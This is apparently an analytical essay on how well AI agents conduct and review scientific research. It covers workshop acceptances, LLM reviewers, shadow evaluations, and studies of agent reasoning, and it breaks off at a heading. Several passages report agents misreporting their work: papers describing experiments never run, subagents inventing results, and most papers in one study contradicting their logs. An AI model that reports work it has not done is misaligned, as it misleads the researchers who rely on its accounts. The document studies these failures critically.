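The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was part of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. It invited papers about the limits of deep learning, including ideas that hadn't worked. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that the company chose the workshop for its broad scope, and argues that science needs to publish negative results more often. That is fair, but the choice also made the task easier. Most new ideas in machine learning fail, so a system can have plenty of negative results to report even if it can't find a method that works.

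The organisers and the conference's leadership agreed to the test in advance. The team submitted three of the 43 papers that the workshop reviewed. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones, and could decline to review such papers. The paper on the penalty scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in about the top 45% of submissions and above the average threshold for acceptance. The other two papers did not reach that threshold.

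As agreed beforehand, the team withdrew the paper before publication because researchers had not yet settled whether AI-written papers belong in the scientific record. The organisers therefore skipped the meta-review, in which they would normally make the final decision. Sakana AI conceded in 2025 that the organisers could in theory still have rejected the paper. Lu and colleagues report that the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it.

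The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. The team's own researchers also reviewed the papers. They rated the accepted paper a borderline accept for a workshop and a borderline reject for the main conference, and would have rejected the other two from both.

No person edited any of the papers, but people chose which ones to submit. They picked ideas that suited the workshop and seemed feasible, dropped experiments whose code was faulty or didn't match the hypothesis, and looked through the drafts for broken citations and missing figures. They also downloaded the pest images by hand. Yamada and colleagues give the numbers in the supplement:

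| Paper | Ideas to choose from | Experiments | Write-ups | Known review scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization (accepted) | 25 | 8 | 24 | 6, 7, 6 |
| Label noise | the same 25 | 6 | 7 | 3, 3 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | 3, 7, 4 |

The technical report gives different numbers of ideas, about twenty in each of two batches.

### How much one acceptance in three can show

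If each AI paper had the same 70% chance of acceptance as an average submission, the probability of exactly one acceptance in three would be 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.19. If each had only a 20% chance, the probability would be 3 × 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.38. The result is therefore twice as likely if the papers were much worse than average as if they were average. Even a 10% chance fits the result better than 70%, with a probability of 0.24.

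So the test is weak evidence against the claim that the system writes papers of average human quality. It can't show much more because it covered only three papers. By the usual 95% standard, one success in three is compatible with any acceptance rate from about 1% to about 91%.

In its 2026 announcement, Sakana AI said that the paper had scored higher than 55% of the human-written papers. But it was the best of three AI submissions. The best of three randomly chosen human submissions would on average rank at the 75th percentile, and the chance that all three would rank below the 55th percentile is only about one in six (0.55³ = 0.17).

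The selection beforehand makes the result even harder to interpret, because the accepted paper was one of 24 write-ups of the same idea. If only one write-up in twenty were good enough for the workshop, a batch of 24 would still have a 71% chance (1 − 0.95²⁴) of containing at least one. If the person choosing could always recognise it, a system that fails 95% of the time could match the average human submission. The real advantage must have been smaller, because 24 versions of one idea share many of its faults and nobody chooses perfectly, but the accepted paper did come from by far the largest batch.

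The team replies that without filtering, the system would still have written the same papers, along with many worse ones, at greater cost. They compare themselves to a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects that people secretly wrote the paper, but it also implies that people supplied some of the scientific judgment, since deciding which results are worth reporting is part of research. Yamada and colleagues themselves think that the system lacks "taste", the sense of whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery.

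Peer review also adds noise. In 2021 the NeurIPS conference, another leading machine learning venue, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Of the papers that were not withdrawn, both committees accepted 99, both rejected 462, and they disagreed about 203. A paper accepted by one committee had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other. In a similar experiment at the same conference in 2014, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers.

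The committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, so acceptance is some evidence of quality. But one committee accepted 17% of the papers that the other rejected. If the decisions were independent, someone who submitted five such papers would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one accepted. Individual reviewers also disagreed. One gave the pest-detection paper a 7, as high as any score the accepted paper got, while another gave it a 3 and called its conclusions misleading.

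Reviewers are better at noticing faults that are visible on the page. One rejected the label-noise paper as an unfinished draft, with question marks in place of references and figures too small to read. A reference that looks normal but doesn't exist is easier to miss, and ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology, found invented references in papers it had accepted. Checking a paper's code takes much longer than checking its references. Closer grading avoids some of these problems. In a shadow evaluation, for example, researchers assess an agent's attempt at a question they have just worked on themselves.

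### Letting an LLM do the reviewing

Human reviewers can't grade hundreds of machine-written papers, so the team built the Automated Reviewer. OpenAI's o4-mini writes five reviews of a paper, following the guidelines for NeurIPS reviewers, then acts as a senior reviewer and uses all five to decide whether to accept it. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions on ICLR papers with the conference's own. For a human benchmark, they used the 2021 experiment, treating one committee's decisions as correct and scoring the other's against them.

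| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Share of rejected papers it accepts (false positives) | Share of accepted papers it rejects (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a reviewer is right about accepted papers and how often it is right about rejected ones. The 2025 papers are the fairer test, because o4-mini can't have learned in training whether they were accepted. The Automated Reviewer correctly judged 83% of the accepted papers and 48% of the rejected ones from that year. For the human committee, the two numbers are reversed. The averages match, and Sakana AI concludes that the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance", but the Automated Reviewer tends to accept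 bad papers, while people tend to reject good ones.

If a conference would accept 30 of 100 papers, then at these rates the Automated Reviewer would accept about 61, including 36 that the conference would reject. A human committee would accept about 26, including 12 that the conference would reject. The 36 papers that only the Automated Reviewer would accept are the main concern when using it to judge whether machine-written papers are good enough.

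The leniency depends heavily on the prompt. In one comparison, when Yamada and colleagues told the model to reject any paper it was uncertain about, false positives fell from 45% to 18% and false negatives rose from 15% to 41%, with almost no change in balanced accuracy. With its standard prompt, written for a top conference, the Automated Reviewer scored all three workshop papers below the acceptance threshold. With a prompt adjusted for a workshop, it scored one above the threshold, the same paper that the human reviewers had liked.

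The comparison with people is also inexact, because the human figures come from a different conference. And for ICLR, the dataset had the final versions of accepted papers but the original versions of rejected ones, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

The team then used the Automated Reviewer to score papers that The AI Scientist had written with different LLMs, from GPT-4 to models released in mid-2025. Papers written with newer models got higher scores, and release date accounted for about half of the variation (R² = 0.52). With recent models, the average paper came close to the borderline for workshop acceptance. Sakana AI calls this trend a "scaling law" and expects future versions to be much better. Scores also rose when the system could make more attempts at each experiment.

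But an LLM gave all these scores, and it may give higher scores for fluent writing and tidy figures, which newer models are better at, even if the research hasn't improved. When the team studied one of the system's papers closely, they found that spotting its real weaknesses took expertise in the subject, and that the Automated Reviewer had only partly caught them. The samples are also small, since each point on the chart averages three or six papers. Better models very likely write better papers, but the chart can't show how much of the rise in scores comes from better science.

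### Zochi and the higher bar

Another system, Zochi, from the company Intology, produced a paper about weaknesses in language models' safeguards. The ACL conference accepted it in 2025 for its main programme, which took only about a fifth of submissions. Intology reported a meta-review score of 4 out of 5, which it said placed the paper in the top 8.2% of submissions. This is much better evidence of quality than the workshop result, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions.

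The ACL acceptance is weaker evidence of what a machine can do alone. Intology says people made the figures, formatted the citations and made minor fixes. Yamada and colleagues say that people steered the experiments for earlier workshop papers that Zochi contributed to, but they were describing a competitor, and what they say may not apply to the ACL paper. The acceptance would also be less impressive if Intology had generated many other papers and thrown them away.

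Acceptance depends heavily on the venue, as the papers from a third system, Carl, show. People wrote the papers' related-work sections and edited other parts. According to Sakana AI, reviewers in an ICLR 2025 track for very short papers recommended rejection on average, but the track accepted the papers anyway because it aimed to be inclusive.

### What reviewers can't see

These acceptances show that an AI system can write papers that researchers, reading with ordinary care, think worth presenting to their colleagues. A selective conference has now accepted such work too, though it was produced with some human help. This is progress under a definition of AGI based on results, but a paper whose experiment couldn't answer the question it posed is a poor example of a scientific result. The models behind the workshop paper date from 2024, so its mistakes don't show what current models can do.

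Acceptance is a poor guide to how the system worked, because a paper can describe work that never happened. The label-noise paper reported that temperature scaling, a standard way of correcting overconfident predictions, brought only limited improvement. Yamada and colleagues found that the system had written code for temperature scaling but never used it. They think the model that wrote the paper had the plans and code in its input and treated the plan as if it were a result. One reviewer complained that the effect of temperature scaling was unclear, but someone had to check the code to learn that the method had never been used.

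The accepted paper is harder to interpret. It reported that the experiments contradicted the original hypothesis that the penalty would help. The system may have given up the hypothesis because it weighed the evidence, as a scientist would, or because it followed its prompt. The instructions for writing the paper were tailored to a workshop on negative results, and so favored reporting a failure whatever the experiments showed.

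The errors also don't show whether the system reasoned. People accidentally test on their training data and misdescribe their methods too, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. To test whether the evidence affected the system's conclusion, researchers could give it results in which the penalty worked, keep the prompt the same, and see whether the conclusion changed. Or they could follow the agent's steps as it works, as experiments on how agents reason during research do.

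## Expert judgment: close grading and surveys of scientists

The workshop reviewers didn't notice that the accepted paper's experiment couldn't test its hypothesis. People who have spent months on the same question should be harder to mislead, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had such people grade agents' work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In these "shadow evaluations", an agent gets the main question of a paper that isn't public yet, so it can't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the paper, who know where the difficulties are, then review the agent's attempt as if it were a conference submission.

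### Two questions, six days

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether an LLM's personality breaks down into traits that people can measure and control by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as patient records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new records differ from the examples it works from. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data changes harmlessly, and the alarm had to use a distinctive property of this kind of model.

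Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each agent had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 of model credits, processors for experiments and full web access, and it could send drafts to several AI reviewers. Besides granting the extension, the team only fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite of each paper.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed a fault that kept crashing four rented machines. In a survey before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, but this didn't happen. The graders still rejected both papers, although they found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and close to their own first ideas.

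| Criterion | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and sorted the failures into five kinds. The most damaging was poor judgment about what good research requires. The TabPFN agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The personality agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words from a list of typical vocabulary, so a model could score well just by learning those words.

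The agents also responded to criticism without imagination. When AI reviewers found a basic flaw, the agents usually added caveats or weakened their claims without changing the experiment. One AI reviewer complained that a draft contained "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

The agents seldom backtracked far enough. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left, but it never looked for a seventh approach and instead wrote a paper arguing that the task couldn't be done.

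The agents managed time and money badly. The personality agent set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent.

And they lost track of instructions. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them unread.

The team did not find the agents hiding or misreporting results. Subagents, which the main agent creates to do part of the work, invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

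To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, the team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for the model. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Its experiments were again too small and its contribution wasn't new. It did find a real dataset that had shifted over time or between places, whereas the Opus agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. The team reports no score from Nguyen for this run, so the comparison rests on the team's own reading.

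### What two rejections can show

NeurIPS rejects most papers. In the conference's 2021 experiment, each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, and at that rate two average human submissions would both be rejected about 56% of the time (0.75²). The graders' reasons are much better evidence than their verdicts because readers can check the reasons, for example by considering whether six failures prove an impossibility.

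The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are co-authors of the study. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, commented that it "basically misses the point of our paper", which is a hard standard for an agent that had never seen Africa's paper. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence.

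Bias can't explain most of the criticisms, though, because the agents' AI reviewers made many of the same ones without having seen the original papers. One wrote that failure with six hand-designed statistics didn't establish that nothing would work. (Whether these reviewers can recognise good research is unknown. The agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it never saw a good one.)

A bigger gap is that no skilled researcher attempted the same task with six days and the same budget, while the original authors had months. More time might not have helped agents that stopped early, but the design also required a paper and gave them no way to report failure, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its grand negative conclusion.

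The models tested are also no longer the best available. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team.

Another group, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), tested newer models on a related task in *Into the Unknown*. They asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and to say what a successful one must contain. One proposal was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Nine agents each attempted all 15 proposals, given the requirements in advance and no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met every requirement, and 114 failed an integrity check, most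 often because they reported work that nobody had done or numbers that contradicted the logs.

GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed it. So newer models can be much more trustworthy, though none met the scientists' full standard. But GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, so its lead over the other agents is less certain. The standard was also strict, since one failed item was enough to fail a paper. No human team attempted the same tasks.

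Lee's team found far more false claims than Kirgis's team did. This may be partly because the integrity check counts any mismatch between a paper and its code, whatever the cause, whereas Kirgis's team was looking for deception. Kirgis's team had also told the main agent to double-check its subagents' work.

### What scientists think of AI's hypotheses

Grading a whole paper takes days, but a scientist can rate a hypothesis in minutes. So for *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge hypotheses about the puzzles in their own papers. An LLM extracted each paper's puzzle, background facts and hypotheses, and the team discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to revealing the hypotheses. Then 26 LLMs proposed their own hypotheses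 from the remaining puzzles and background facts.

Each author received five of the hypotheses and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They knew that an AI had written the hypotheses, and they didn't rate any human ones, so the survey can't show whether AI or human hypotheses are better.

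The nineteen models without reasoning training tended to propose similar ideas. The seven reasoning models proposed more varied ideas, and their spread was statistically indistinguishable from that of the human authors. Model size didn't fully explain the difference. This is some evidence that written reasoning helps with open-ended work as well as with mathematics, though the two groups of models may differ in other ways.

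Both kinds of model rarely predicted that something has no effect. Such a prediction, for example that a popular supplement does nothing for memory, is a substantive null hypothesis, and it matters because it marks where a theory stops applying. Researchers proposed one in about 0.8% of the papers, and every model did so far less often, including systems that could search the web. In 90.6% of the cases where a paper had proposed a null, none of the models did.

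Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from the scientific literature, because researchers tend to leave negative results unpublished. Training models to please users could also be responsible, but models that hadn't yet had that training didn't consistently propose more nulls. The scientists who wrote the papers may also have seen preliminary results before they bet on a null, which would have given them an advantage.

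This failing differs from the one in the shadow evaluations, where the agents too readily concluded that nothing worked. They reached a negative result when their experiments failed, whereas a null hypothesis is a negative prediction that someone thinks is worth testing from the start.

The survey also gives a reason to be wary of AI graders. When Bao's team asked LLMs to rate the same hypotheses, the LLMs' scores correlated only weakly with the scientists' (never above 0.35). The LLMs rarely called an idea bad, and they rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Checking a paper against a list of requirements, as in *Into the Unknown*, leaves less room for this kind of leniency than asking for an overall impression.

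### Predicting without explaining

A system can predict well without having a usable explanation. In *EurekaBench*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure prediction and explanation separately. They worked with specialists in six fields to turn 26 partly solved scientific problems into tasks. In one task, the agent has to explain why models of the same fusion reactor predict very different power outputs. It runs experiments in a simulator for up to four hours, then submits a written mechanism, a program that uses the mechanism to make predictions, and a log of the experiments.

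The scoring has three parts. Judges check whether the mechanism respects basic assumptions of the field. The program makes predictions on data that the agent hasn't seen. Then the judges go through a list of insights, 306 across all the tasks, and decide which ones follow from the mechanism. For each task, the combined score is

(P + I) / (n_P + n_I)

where P and I are the points for predictions and insights, and n_P and n_I are the most points available for each. If the mechanism violates any basic assumption, the combined score is zero.

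| | Combined score | Predictive accuracy | Insights | Tasks with a violated assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.8% | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.7% | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.3% | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 63.7% | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The best agents predicted almost as well as the human scientists' mechanisms, but explained much less. Accuracy was also a poor guide to insight among the agents. When two attempted the same problem, the more accurate one scored lower on insight about 40% of the time.

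The human scores come from the current state of research on each problem, which took far longer than four hours. The list of insights is also partly based on that research, so humans are graded partly on insights they had already found. An agent that found something true but unexpected would get no credit for it.

But the agents' insight scores are probably too high. The judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could use the simulator to work out what a mechanism implied. When they counted only insights that the agent itself had stated and tested, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. A fusion specialist thought its work on the reactor was the best of the submissions they had reviewed, but closer to the work of a master's student than a researcher.

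Specialists who read the logs found that agents adjusted a model until it fitted the data, then presented the fit as an explanation. For example, in a task about how a worm searches for food, an agent tuned the strength of connections between nerve cells to match a target response and called the result a mechanism. The specialists also found that agents correctly rejected mechanisms that the evidence contradicted.

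Some low scores reflect good conduct. In a task about how worms navigate, GPT-6 Astra wrote that it had established no mechanism, because the simulator didn't define the signals Astra was supposed to explain. Claude Fable 5.1 offered a mechanism for the same task without testing whether it reproduced the behaviour. If Astra was right about the simulator, a careful scientist would have done the same, but agents get no credit in the insight score for admitting that they don't know.

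### Reasoning, taste or training

The shadow evaluation team disagrees about why the agents failed. Some members blame a lack of creativity, some blame bad logic, and others blame an inability to abandon an early conclusion. Each explanation has different implications for whether AGI needs human-style reasoning.

The agent concluded from six failures that success was impossible, even though an AI reviewer had spotted the mistake and the agent had its review. In the fusion task, Claude Fable 5.1 suspected that one of its results came from a numerical setting in the simulator, but never changed the setting to find out. In both cases the relevant doubt was in writing, and it didn't change what the agent did next. Human-style reasoning includes testing a doubt and revising the plan, so these agents had only part of it, and their research suffered. That supports the view that open-ended research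 needs such reasoning in practice, though it doesn't rule out some untried method.

Perhaps the agents lacked taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models, working alone and in teams, propose and rank five experiments each from recent papers on language technology. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments. A model's top-ranked experiment was the most valuable of its five more often than chance would predict, but Kanke couldn't show that the ranking beat taking the experiment the model had written down first. AI models judged the value, and no researchers ranked the same experiments, so we don't know how much better a person would do.

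If the problem is taste, a machine might still not need human-style reasoning, because it may be able to learn taste from examples. Bao's team trained a fairly small model on their scientists' ratings. When given two biology hypotheses, the model correctly identified 69% of the time which one a scientist had rated as more novel, while the best existing models of human preferences did no better than chance. Conference reviewers agree with each other about which of two papers is better 61% of the time, though that is a different task. But the scientists in the survey were more willing to pursue familiar, probable ideas than novel ones, so a model trained to predict what they would pursue might avoid the surprising ideas that science also needs. Poor taste in ideas also doesn't explain the shadow evaluations very well, since the graders liked the agents' initial ideas.

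The remaining possibility is that developers haven't trained models for this kind of work. When Geng's team told Claude Fable 5.1 which insights to look for, the contribution of insights to its combined score rose by 32.5 percentage points on a neuroscience problem and 15.8 on the fusion problem. So it could find many more insights once someone else chose the questions. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that training also explains the wasted time, because models learn from text written by people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

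Failures of training may disappear with the next model, so they are weak evidence about what AGI requires. But if better training works by teaching agents to test their doubts and change their plans, as scientists are supposed to, its success would be evidence for human-style reasoning. To show that these habits are unnecessary, an agent would have to do good open-ended research without them, and none of the agents here did. Systems that produce computer-checked proofs depend less on these habits, because the proof checker rejects bad arguments even when the model would have kept them.

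## Experiments on how AI agents reason when they do science

In the shadow evaluations, which covered only a handful of runs, agents wrote down doubts about their work and then failed to act on them. Ríos-García and colleagues looked for the same habits in eight scientific domains. They ran agents more than 25,000 times and had an LLM label every step in more than 600 of those runs.

### The tasks

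In four of the domains, the agent only has to follow a well-known method correctly. These domains are simulating molecules, modelling a catalyst's surface, training a program to predict the properties of materials, and operating a real atomic force microscope. Three other domains call for inquiry because the agent has to discover a hidden fact, such as the structure of a molecule, the ions in a solution, or the wiring of a resistor network. Planning how to synthesise a molecule falls in between, since the agent has to search many routes but has no hidden fact to discover.

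The team tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, models from 2024 and 2025, in two simple scaffolds. In one, ReAct, the model writes its thoughts and tool requests in a single stream of text. The other uses model providers' structured format for tool requests. Agents could call the model 20 to 40 times per task.

The ion task simulates the exercise with the unknown salt. The agent can look up which ions are possible, which reagents it has, and what colours to expect from solids and flames. It can mix solutions, measure acidity, filter off a solid or run a flame test, and a program calculates the chemical equilibrium and reports what a chemist would see. Tests use up the sample (a flame test takes 1 mL), and their order matters. If the agent adds sodium hydroxide to the whole sample, it can no longer use a flame test to find out whether the sample originally contained sodium. At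 the end, the agent submits a list of ions and scores a point only if the list is right.

The easiest version has three to five candidate ions that behave very differently. The broadest has 15 or more, some of which react alike. With 15 ions there are 2^15 = 32,768 possible answers, so the agent needs tests that rule out many at once.

The table gives the best success rate that any combination of model and scaffold achieved.

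| Task | Narrowest version | Broadest version |
|---|---|---|
| Building a surface | 100% | (one version) |
| Predicting material properties | 100% | (one version) |
| Simulating molecules | 80% | 70% |
| Operating the microscope | 100% | 40% |
| Planning a synthesis | 88% | 38% |
| Resistor network | 73% | (one version) |
| Molecular structure | 42% | 39% |
| Ions in solution | 60% | 28% |

Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents approach the ceiling on routine workflows but fall below 60% on the broadest versions of the ion and molecular structure tasks. However, agents don't always do better on workflows than on tasks that require inquiry. Operating the microscope is a workflow, yet no agent succeeded at the third of its four versions, which gave less guidance than the first. The best agent did much better on the resistor networks, which require inquiry.

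### From a run to a graph

Suppose an agent writes that a solution probably contains silver, adds chloride, and sees a white solid. The labelling model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, marks the guess as a hypothesis, the addition as a test and the white solid as evidence, then links the hypothesis to the test and the test to the evidence. If the solid then dissolves in hot water, as lead chloride would, that result contradicts the hypothesis. If the agent changes its hypothesis to lead, that adds a link from "silver" to "lead".

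The team then searched each graph for patterns such as untested claims, which are hypotheses with no link to a test, and ignored evidence, which is a result that leads to nothing.

| Share of runs in which the agent... | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| made an untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| never updated a belief | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
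| revised a belief after a refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| ran several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out a molecule's structure. It asked a tool for molecules with the right formula and got 20 candidates, including the correct one, but it guessed structures one at a time instead of working through the list. DENDRAL, the 1965 program, solved the same kind of problem by checking its candidates against the molecule's mass spectrum, following explicit rules that a chemist could inspect. An LLM has no such rules, so Ríos-García and colleagues had to reconstruct Claude's reasoning from its actions and from what it wrote, which may not reflect how it reached its answer.

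In another run, the agent proposed that a compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed a signal from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

### What the percentages count

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that the 68% is the share of runs in which agents ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence they ignored. The labelling model counts every tool result as evidence, and an average run of the ion task has about 39 messages from the agent. If each message produced one result and the agent used 97% of them, it would still ignore at least one in about 70% of runs (1 − 0.97³⁹). This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5,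 the strongest model, had the worst figure, since it also made the most tool calls. It may also partly explain why agents ignored evidence more often in workflows (82%) than in inquiry (60%), because a workflow can produce many routine messages that need no response.

The method probably also misses some uses of evidence. The labelling model had instructions to leave out uncertain links, and it read each run in windows of 20 messages, so it could easily miss an agent's use of a result from much earlier. Every missing link makes the agent appear to have ignored evidence. Three experts checked the labels on 25 runs and agreed with the model 95.7% of the time, but they appear to have judged only the labels and links the model supplied, which wouldn't reveal the ones it left out.

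An agent whose first idea is right has no reason to change it, so some of the 71% of runs without an update may have been reasonable. The 26% is also a share of all runs, including those in which nothing refuted the agent's hypothesis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a belief after a refutation in 41% of its runs and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%, which is better than the overall figures suggest. However, the supplement gives inconsistent revision rates, with 41% for Claude and 21% for GPT-4o in its table but 4% and 1% in the text that discusses the table.

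A separate analysis that didn't rely on an LLM provides more convincing evidence. Two experts read 773 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o and marked what the agents did at each step. They found 1,465 cases where an agent repeated tool calls without taking in anything new, and only 176 where an agent recognised a dead end and tried something else. So the failing is real and common, even if the exact rates are uncertain.

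### What predicts success

The team also wanted to know why some agents succeeded more often than others. They wrote multiple-choice questions for each domain, some testing knowledge and others reasoning, and used the answers to estimate each model's ability with a standard formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a = 1, a model whose ability is two units above the difficulty has an 88% chance.

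A second statistical model used these abilities to predict success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the model explained, the combination of domain and version for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The paper's abstract credits the 41.4% to the base model as a whole, but the body credits it to reasoning ability. (An appendix gives 45.2% for knowledge and reasoning together.)

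Agents completed many workflows without disciplined reasoning, so useful scientific work doesn't always require it. But following a known procedure doesn't require forming hypotheses, so this is weak evidence about whether a machine could do the rest of science without them. Agents did much worse on tasks where the answer was hidden, and on those tasks, agents that scored better on measures of reasoning were more successful.

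"Reasoning ability" here means getting multiple-choice questions right, by whatever route, so this result doesn't quite show that inquiry needs human-style reasoning. With only three models, it is also hard to separate that ability from the other differences between them. GPT-OSS-120B got 60% of the reasoning questions about ions right, close to Claude's 70%, but solved only 16% of the easiest ion tasks, against Claude's 60%. Part of the gap in solved tasks may come from formatting, because 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs contained malformed responses, such as a missing closing tag.

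The best test would compare runs of the same task by the same model to see whether the agent succeeded more often when it tested and revised its ideas. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

Ríos-García and colleagues also conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix the problem, but the 1.5% figure is weak support for this. Their statistical model gives each scaffold one average effect across all models, so a scaffold that helps one model and hurts another can appear to have little effect. GPT-OSS-120B never managed to build a surface in ReAct but always succeeded in the other scaffold, while Claude did better in ReAct on the ion task. The team also tested only simple scaffolds, as they acknowledge.

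According to MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?*, a scaffold called OpenCode beat ReAct with all five models tested, averaging 67.4% to ReAct's 60.5%. The university's researchers still don't regard scaffolds as the fundamental fix, because agentic scaffolds made no difference to some strong models and made others worse.

A scaffold can also make an agent follow a scientist's routine. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) asked GPT-5.5 which crystal structures a simulation would favour, and why. In an ordinary planning scaffold, 83% of the agent's steps were tests and none were explicit updates to a belief. The new scaffold made the agent register each hypothesis with a probability, which it could change only by attaching evidence. It could declare a hypothesis supported at 80% or above and refuted at 20% or below. With this scaffold, the agent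 went through the full cycle of proposing, testing and revising hypotheses. For example, it initially gave one textbook explanation a probability of 50%, then lowered it to 14% based on the evidence.

Each condition had only three runs, and the scaffold's tools made belief updates easy to count. Takahara and Mizoguchi also don't show that the agent's answers improved. The agent never abandoned a hypothesis it had initially rated above 70%, which could mean that it judged well from the start or that it didn't test its favourites hard enough. Still, the experiment shows that the habits Ríos-García and colleagues looked for can come from the software around a model.

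### Head starts and repeated attempts

Ríos-García and colleagues tested whether agents would do better with a good start. They inserted steps from earlier runs into the history of a new one, repeating the tool calls so that the results were real. The agent then continued as if it had done the work itself.

When agents were predicting material properties, giving them only one or two steps from a successful run raised their success rate. In the ion and molecular structure tasks, success rose only when the agent received all but the last one or two steps. Late steps from a failed run cut success on those tasks to 12% or less, while agents predicting material properties still succeeded at least 40% of the time.

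The team takes this as evidence that the weakness lies in the model. But a human chemist would also find it easier to take over from a colleague just before the end, when only the answer is left to read off, than after the first two tests. The damage from failed runs is better evidence, because a careful investigator should be able to notice a colleague's mistake, though the colleague may have used too much of the sample for anyone to correct it.

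The experiment also measured reliability. If an agent has the same chance p of success on every attempt, its chance of succeeding k times in a row is

p^k

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time, the best score on the easiest ion task, has about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of succeeding five times in a row. At 28%, the best score on the broadest version, the chance of succeeding just twice in a row is also about 8%. Even an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of five successes in a row.

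The chance of solving a task on every attempt falls more slowly if some tasks are easy and others impossible. An agent that always solved the same 28% of tasks and never solved the others would have a 28% chance of solving a randomly chosen task five times in a row. In the experiment, the chance fell below 5% within four to six attempts in the ion and molecular structure tasks, so the agents weren't just solving the same tasks every time. But the team had chosen tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time, which excluded tasks they could solve reliably and made a steep fall more likely.

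Low reliability matters much less when someone can check the answers. With a 60% success rate per attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 99%. But a chemist with a truly unknown sample has no known answer to compare against, and needs some other way to tell which attempt was right.

### Newer models

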